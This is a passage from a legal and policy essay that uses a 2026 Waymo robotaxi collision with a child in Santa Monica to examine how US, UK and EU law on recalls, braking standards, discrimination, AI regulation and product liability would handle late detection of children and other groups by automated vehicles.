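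### The Santa Monica collision

A crash in Santa Monica, California, has already raised some of these questions. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The child got out of the last of five queuing cars and ran across the road from behind a large SUV. The taxi was travelling at 17 miles an hour in a 25-mile-an-hour zone, having left a 15-mile-an-hour zone about 40 feet earlier. She had minor injuries. The Board, which investigates crashes and recommends safety measures, had not yet determined the probable cause.

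Waymo says the taxi worked as it should. According to the company's statement in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the taxi detected the child and braked to under 6 miles an hour before hitting her, while a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. An impact at 14 miles an hour carries more than five times the energy of one at 6. But the human figure comes from Waymo's own model, and the comparison assumes a driver traveling at the same speed as the taxi, so it doesn't address whether 17 miles an hour was too fast.

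Waymo's figures suggest that it was. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 miles an hour takes as much road as stopping from just under 16. If the taxi had kept to 15 and braked at the same point, it would have stopped before reaching her. Waymo can reply that the taxi was well below the posted limit, but that does not settle a negligence claim, since a careful driver beside a row of parked cars at school drop-off time may need to go slower. The child's conduct would count too. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that police said she had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty.

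### Federal power to order a recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened its own investigation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The agency is examining whether the taxi drove with appropriate caution given the school, the hour and the children nearby, and what it did after the impact (NHTSA, 2026). The opening document does not mention slower detection of children.

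The agency could investigate that too. Federal law lets it order a recall when a vehicle's design or performance creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, even if the people at risk are not buyers or passengers. In a 1975 case about truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that a record of failures could be enough, even if the agency had not found the engineering cause. That rule suits trained software, whose errors are hard to trace. A pattern of late braking for children might therefore count as a safety defect, whether or not the agency calls it discrimination. An injured family cannot sue under this law, but anyone can petition the agency to investigate.

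A recall can reach every taxi at once, but someone still has to check that the repair worked. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its taxis passed stopped school buses. In one incident, NHTSA found that a taxi stopped and then drove around the front of a bus, near students who were getting off. On 6 November 2026 the agency opened a "recall query" to find out whether the remedy had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo had reported no collisions.

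### The braking standard for pedestrians

NHTSA can also set minimum requirements before anyone is hurt. Its Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, issued in May 2024, requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), vehicles must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them at up to 45 miles an hour. The agency estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

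The standard only partly covers children. In one test, a child-sized dummy runs out from behind parked cars. The agency corrected this scenario in November 2024 (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). That test is run in daylight, and the tests in darkness use an adult dummy. A car could pass every test and still detect a child late at dusk, as happened to the girl. The standard also has no test with a wheelchair user and does not vary the dummies' skin tone. A carmaker therefore has no federal duty to compare how early its vehicles react to different kinds of pedestrian.

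Large manufacturers must meet the automatic emergency braking mandate by 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031, but the earlier date applies until it adopts the change. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that in preliminary tests, 2025 models struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary, and especially confusing because the Transportation Department is also speeding up approval of self-driving vehicles, which depend on automatic braking.

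Both sides in the girl's case could use the proposal. A defendant could cite the agency's remark that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" as evidence that better detection in the dark was not feasible. Her lawyers could answer that the remark concerns mass-market cars and that a robotaxi company can spend far more on each vehicle's sensors.

Meeting the standard would not defeat her claim, because the federal statute preserves state tort liability even for manufacturers that comply. The Supreme Court applied an exception in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Honda had left an airbag out of a 1987 car when federal rules deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint, and the Court barred a suit that would have removed that choice. A company could try the same argument about sensors, but it would have to show that regulators meant to preserve a choice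 between cameras and lidar and had not simply left a gap in the rules.

### The Rite Aid order and unfair practices

One other federal agency has treated a failure to test software across groups as unlawful in itself. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that these were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas than in mostly white ones. Employees followed customers, accused them in front of others and searched them, including an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid allegedly did not test the system's accuracy before using it or monitor its errors afterwards. The order barred the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images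 and the algorithms built from them.

The FTC relied on its power over unfair practices, so it did not need to prove discrimination. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Putting taxis on the road without testing whether they detect children fits the injury and avoidability conditions well, as long as a pedestrian counts as a consumer. The taxis' overall safety is relevant to the benefits the FTC must weigh, but the practice here would be skipping the test, and it is hard to see how that benefits the public.

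The current FTC is unlikely to bring such a case. It has abandoned disparate-impact claims, and in December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, under the administration's plan to remove orders that burden AI development. Neither step changes the statute's unfairness test, so a later FTC could apply that test to a vehicle company. Many states have their own laws against unfair practices. Massachusetts used its law against Earnest over a lending model the company had allegedly never tested. An attorney general could make a similar allegation about a driverless taxi that had never been tested for how well it detects children.

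## How the United Kingdom and the European Union handle the same failure

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. In Britain and the European Union, a public authority must first approve each new type of vehicle, so an official could check for late detection of children before any taxi carries a passenger. Vehicle law and discrimination law determine whether anyone has to check, and discrimination law in Europe starts from a slightly different test than in the United States.

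### Indirect discrimination

*Indirect discrimination* is the European counterpart of disparate impact. Under section 19 of the UK's Equality Act 2010, it occurs when a neutral "provision, criterion or practice" applied to everybody puts people who share a protected trait, including the claimant, at a particular disadvantage. The person applying the practice has a defence if they can show that it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". The EU's equality directives use nearly the same words, and none of these laws requires intent.

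British law has a close equivalent to the first American step, proving that a practice causes a disparity, but it combines the second and third. The employer must show that its practice is reasonably necessary, which includes explaining why a less harmful one would not do. The logistics company would therefore have to explain why it did not use the model that leaves out the deduction for career breaks, whereas in the United States the rejected dispatcher would have to find that model herself. A British court also weighs the harm against the benefit, so even a useful practice can be unlawful.

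British claimants have an easier first step too. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants challenged a test required for promotion. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the gap, although the Home Office could still show that a particular candidate had failed for an unrelated reason, such as arriving late. The ruling helps anyone rejected by a trained model with hundreds of inputs. An employment tribunal can also award uncapped compensation, including for injured feelings, whereas Title VII allows none for disparate impact. If the discrimination was unintended, the tribunal must consider other remedies first.

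### Services and public bodies under the Equality Act

The Equality Act forbids businesses that serve the public from discriminating against a person "requiring the service". This covers a wheelchair user trying to book a robotaxi but, as in the United States, does not cover a nine-year-old girl crossing in front of one. Even as a passenger, she could not claim age discrimination, because this part of the Act does not protect under-18s from it.

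The Act also bars public bodies from discriminating when they exercise a public function, whether or not the person affected is a customer. If the girl uses a wheelchair, her lawyers could argue that the government discriminated indirectly by authorising a taxi that detects wheelchair users late. No court appears to have considered this argument, and the government would answer that the taxis' overall safety justified its decision.

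The separate public sector equality duty requires public bodies to have due regard to eliminating discrimination and advancing equality of opportunity. It covers age for children too, except in schools and children's homes. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the police had scanned crowds with facial recognition without checking whether it performed worse for some races or for one sex, and the supplier would not disclose its training data. The Court of Appeal had no clear evidence that the software was biased, but it still found a breach of the duty because the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out.

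A minister who authorised a self-driving taxi without asking how well it detects children or wheelchair users would be open to the same challenge. But the duty concerns how the decision is made, so an official who asked, found a gap and gave sensible reasons for accepting it might well comply. A court can quash an authorisation made in breach of the duty, but it will not award a pedestrian damages on that ground.

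### The Law Commissions' warning

The UK government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which recommend legal reforms, to review self-driving vehicles. Their *Automated Vehicles* (2020) warned that a vehicle could be safer overall but still serve protected groups badly. Its software might not have learned to recognise every type of wheelchair and mobility scooter, or might struggle to recognise dark-skinned faces in the dark. A system that recognises pedestrians by their leg movements might miss people in long skirts or robes.

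These were predictions rather than test results. The prediction about skin tone is weaker now because the best-known measured gap no longer appears in the revised study. The prediction about wheelchairs has still not been tested on vehicles. The concern had a precedent in airbags, which engineers first developed with adult men in mind. The American regulator attributed 291 deaths to airbags between 1990 and July 2008.

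Several developers told the Commissions that no vehicle could treat everyone equally. The Commissions accepted some variation. They wanted training data representative of the people in the places where the vehicle would drive, and a minimum level of safety for every group, which together are a better standard than equal miss rates.

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's final report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), recommended that a company seeking authorisation submit an equality impact assessment explaining how it had considered the different people inside and outside the vehicle. Respondents had asked for more, and the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents wanted evidence from tests with people of all races in different daylight, people in robes and skirts, and users of different wheelchairs. The Commissions proposed no new equality duty for regulators because the existing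 one already applied.

### The draft safety principles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 put much of the Law Commissions' scheme into law for Great Britain. A vehicle first needs type approval, official confirmation that its design meets technical standards, and then authorisation as able to drive itself safely and legally. The Act does not appear to require an equality impact assessment, though regulations under it could. However, the authority that grants permits for driverless passenger services must consider whether a service will improve understanding of how to serve older and disabled passengers.

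When deciding on authorisation, the transport secretary must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The latest version is the Department for Transport's draft of 17 June 2026, *Automated vehicles* (2026). Consultation closed on 9 September, according to the law firm CMS, and no final version appears to have been published by early December. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026) reports that the government expects the full framework by late 2027.

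Two of the ten draft principles concern fairness. Principle 6 is that vehicles should improve road safety for all, "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Principle 7 is that vehicles should interact safely with those most at risk in a collision, and its examples include children, older adults and disabled people. Neither mentions race or skin tone. When the Department describes groups of road users, its examples are cyclists and pedestrians, so a reader could take "any group" to mean groups defined by how they travel, not by protected traits.

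Principle 6 also gives the girl limited protection because it concerns only increases in risk, presumably compared with human drivers. A fleet that injures fewer children than human drivers would have complies, even if children's safety has improved less than adults'. A fleet that injured more children would violate the principle, but someone would have to count the injuries to detect it.

The Department rejected a numerical safety target partly because early British fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results, and comparing children with adults would need even more data. Early evidence will therefore have to come from tests before authorisation, which the Department expects to include simulations, track tests and road tests. The draft does not require the results to be reported by group. It asks for representative data only on the human drivers with whom a company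 compares its vehicle, whereas the Commissions had wanted training data to represent the people the vehicle might hit.

Requiring companies to submit late-braking results for a child, an adult and a wheelchair user would fill most of this gap at modest cost. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), by the transport technology industry body ITS UK, supports the draft as a sound basis for regulation.

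### The EU's equality directives and a delivery algorithm

The EU's directives protect different traits in different fields. The race directive of 2000 covers work, education, social protection, and goods and services, including housing. Separate directives cover sex discrimination at work and in goods and services. The general directive covers age, disability, religion or belief, and sexual orientation, but only at work. In 2008 the European Commission proposed extending protection for these traits to services, but governments have never agreed on it. Member states may go further in their own laws, and many do.

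On 31 December 2020, an Italian court applied the rules on discrimination at work to an algorithm. Deliveroo, a food delivery company, ranked its riders by how reliably they turned up for booked sessions and how often they worked at weekend peaks. Higher-ranked riders chose sessions first. A rider who cancelled less than 24 hours ahead could lose points, and the system made no allowance for strikes or illness. Unions in Bologna argued that this indirectly discriminated against riders who went on strike. They relied on the Italian law that implements the general directive and protects personal beliefs.

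The court agreed and awarded the unions €50,000. Deliveroo had built in exceptions for riders injured in a previous session and for faults in its own platform. The court reasoned that because the company could take account of the reason for an absence when it chose to, it could not justify ignoring other reasons.

*CHEZ* (2015) is the closest the EU's highest court has come to a case about a bystander. A Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters at least six metres up in a mostly Roma district, to prevent tampering, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The court held that a shopkeeper in the Roma district who was not Roma could rely on the race directive because she suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbours. But she was a customer, and the girl is not seeking a service. The directives on services also do not cover the girl's age or disability.

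### The AI Act and vehicle approval

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including that their training data be examined for bias. The logistics company's screening program would count as high-risk in the EU because it helps choose whom to hire. These requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The trade body Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the screening program, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

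Even after the 2028 date, these duties will not apply directly to a taxi's detector, because the Act largely exempts products under certain older safety regimes, including type approval for vehicles. Instead, the Act amends the vehicle laws so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future technical rules on AI safety components. The Omnibus did not rewrite those vehicle laws. The title of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) indicates that it amended the AI Act and the regulations on aviation and machinery.

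For now, a driverless taxi in the EU needs approval under technical rules from 2022, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended in March. As first adopted, the rules require the driving system to detect and respond to other road users and take their vulnerability into account. If a crash that threatens human life is unavoidable, the system may not weigh people by their personal characteristics, which would forbid steering toward the lightest object. The 2022 rules do not require a company to compare how early its system detects different groups, so a system that unintentionally detects children later could still be approved.

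Testing for discrimination can raise a privacy problem, because data on race and disability receive special protection in the EU. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for using such data to detect bias. It is unclear whether a vehicle developer can rely on that legal basis, because little of the Act applies to vehicles.

### The girl in London and in Munich

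Suppose the same taxi hits the girl in London or in Munich, after late detection that nobody intended.

| Stage | London | Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Before the taxi carries passengers | Type approval, then authorisation under the safety principles. The equality duty requires officials to consider protected groups | Type approval under the EU's technical rules, with national permission for where it may drive |
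| While the taxi is in service | Annual monitoring of the national fleet; power to suspend an authorisation | Reports to the authorities; power to order a recall |
| After she is hurt: injury claim | Against the insurer if the taxi counts as automated under the 2018 Act, otherwise in negligence or product liability | Against the taxi's keeper and insurer, or the manufacturer under product liability |
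| After she is hurt: discrimination claim | None against a private operator; an untested one against the public body that authorised it | None under the EU directives |

Her injury claim may be simpler than in the United States. Under the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if a vehicle on the government's list of automated vehicles causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay, and she need not prove a defect or carelessness. In June 2026 the government had not listed any vehicles, so the scheme did not yet cover any (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026). The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 replaces the list with authorisation. A court can reduce her award if she was careless. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a 13-year-old who stepped out from behind a school minibus had her award cut by half, though a court would expect less care of a nine-year-old.

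In Germany the keeper of a vehicle is liable without fault, and courts do not normally hold a child under ten responsible for her part in a traffic accident, so her lawyers would not have to defend the way she crossed the road.

The family might still sue the manufacturer, for instance if her losses exceeded the limit on the keeper's liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. An identical taxi in service before then stays under the 1985 directive, which leaves the status of software unclear. The new directive also counts a firm that builds a product for its own use as a manufacturer, so a robotaxi company could not avoid liability by arguing, as it might in the United States, that it sells only rides.

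Under the directive, the taxi is defective if it doesn't offer the safety that people are entitled to expect, and any injured person can claim, not just buyers. Once the family shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its detection results for children. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the taxi was defective. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family has shown that a defect is likely. The company may have a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time would not have allowed anyone to discover the problem. That would be hard to argue here, since the study of eight detectors reported the gap for children in 2023.

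Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December. If a country missed that deadline, the family could not enforce the directive directly against a private company there. Britain is not bound by this directive. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the 1985 directive, and in 2022 the Law Commissions recommended that the government review how the Act applies to new technology.

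A drawback of prompt insurance payments is that nobody needs to examine why the taxi reacted late, unless the insurer tries to recover its money from the manufacturer. The payments may also be too small to make a manufacturer change its design. If a child had died in England or Wales in 2020, her parents would typically have received £15,120 for bereavement, plus funeral costs. American juries can award far more, so testing before authorisation matters more in Britain, but the draft principles there do not yet require any comparison between groups.
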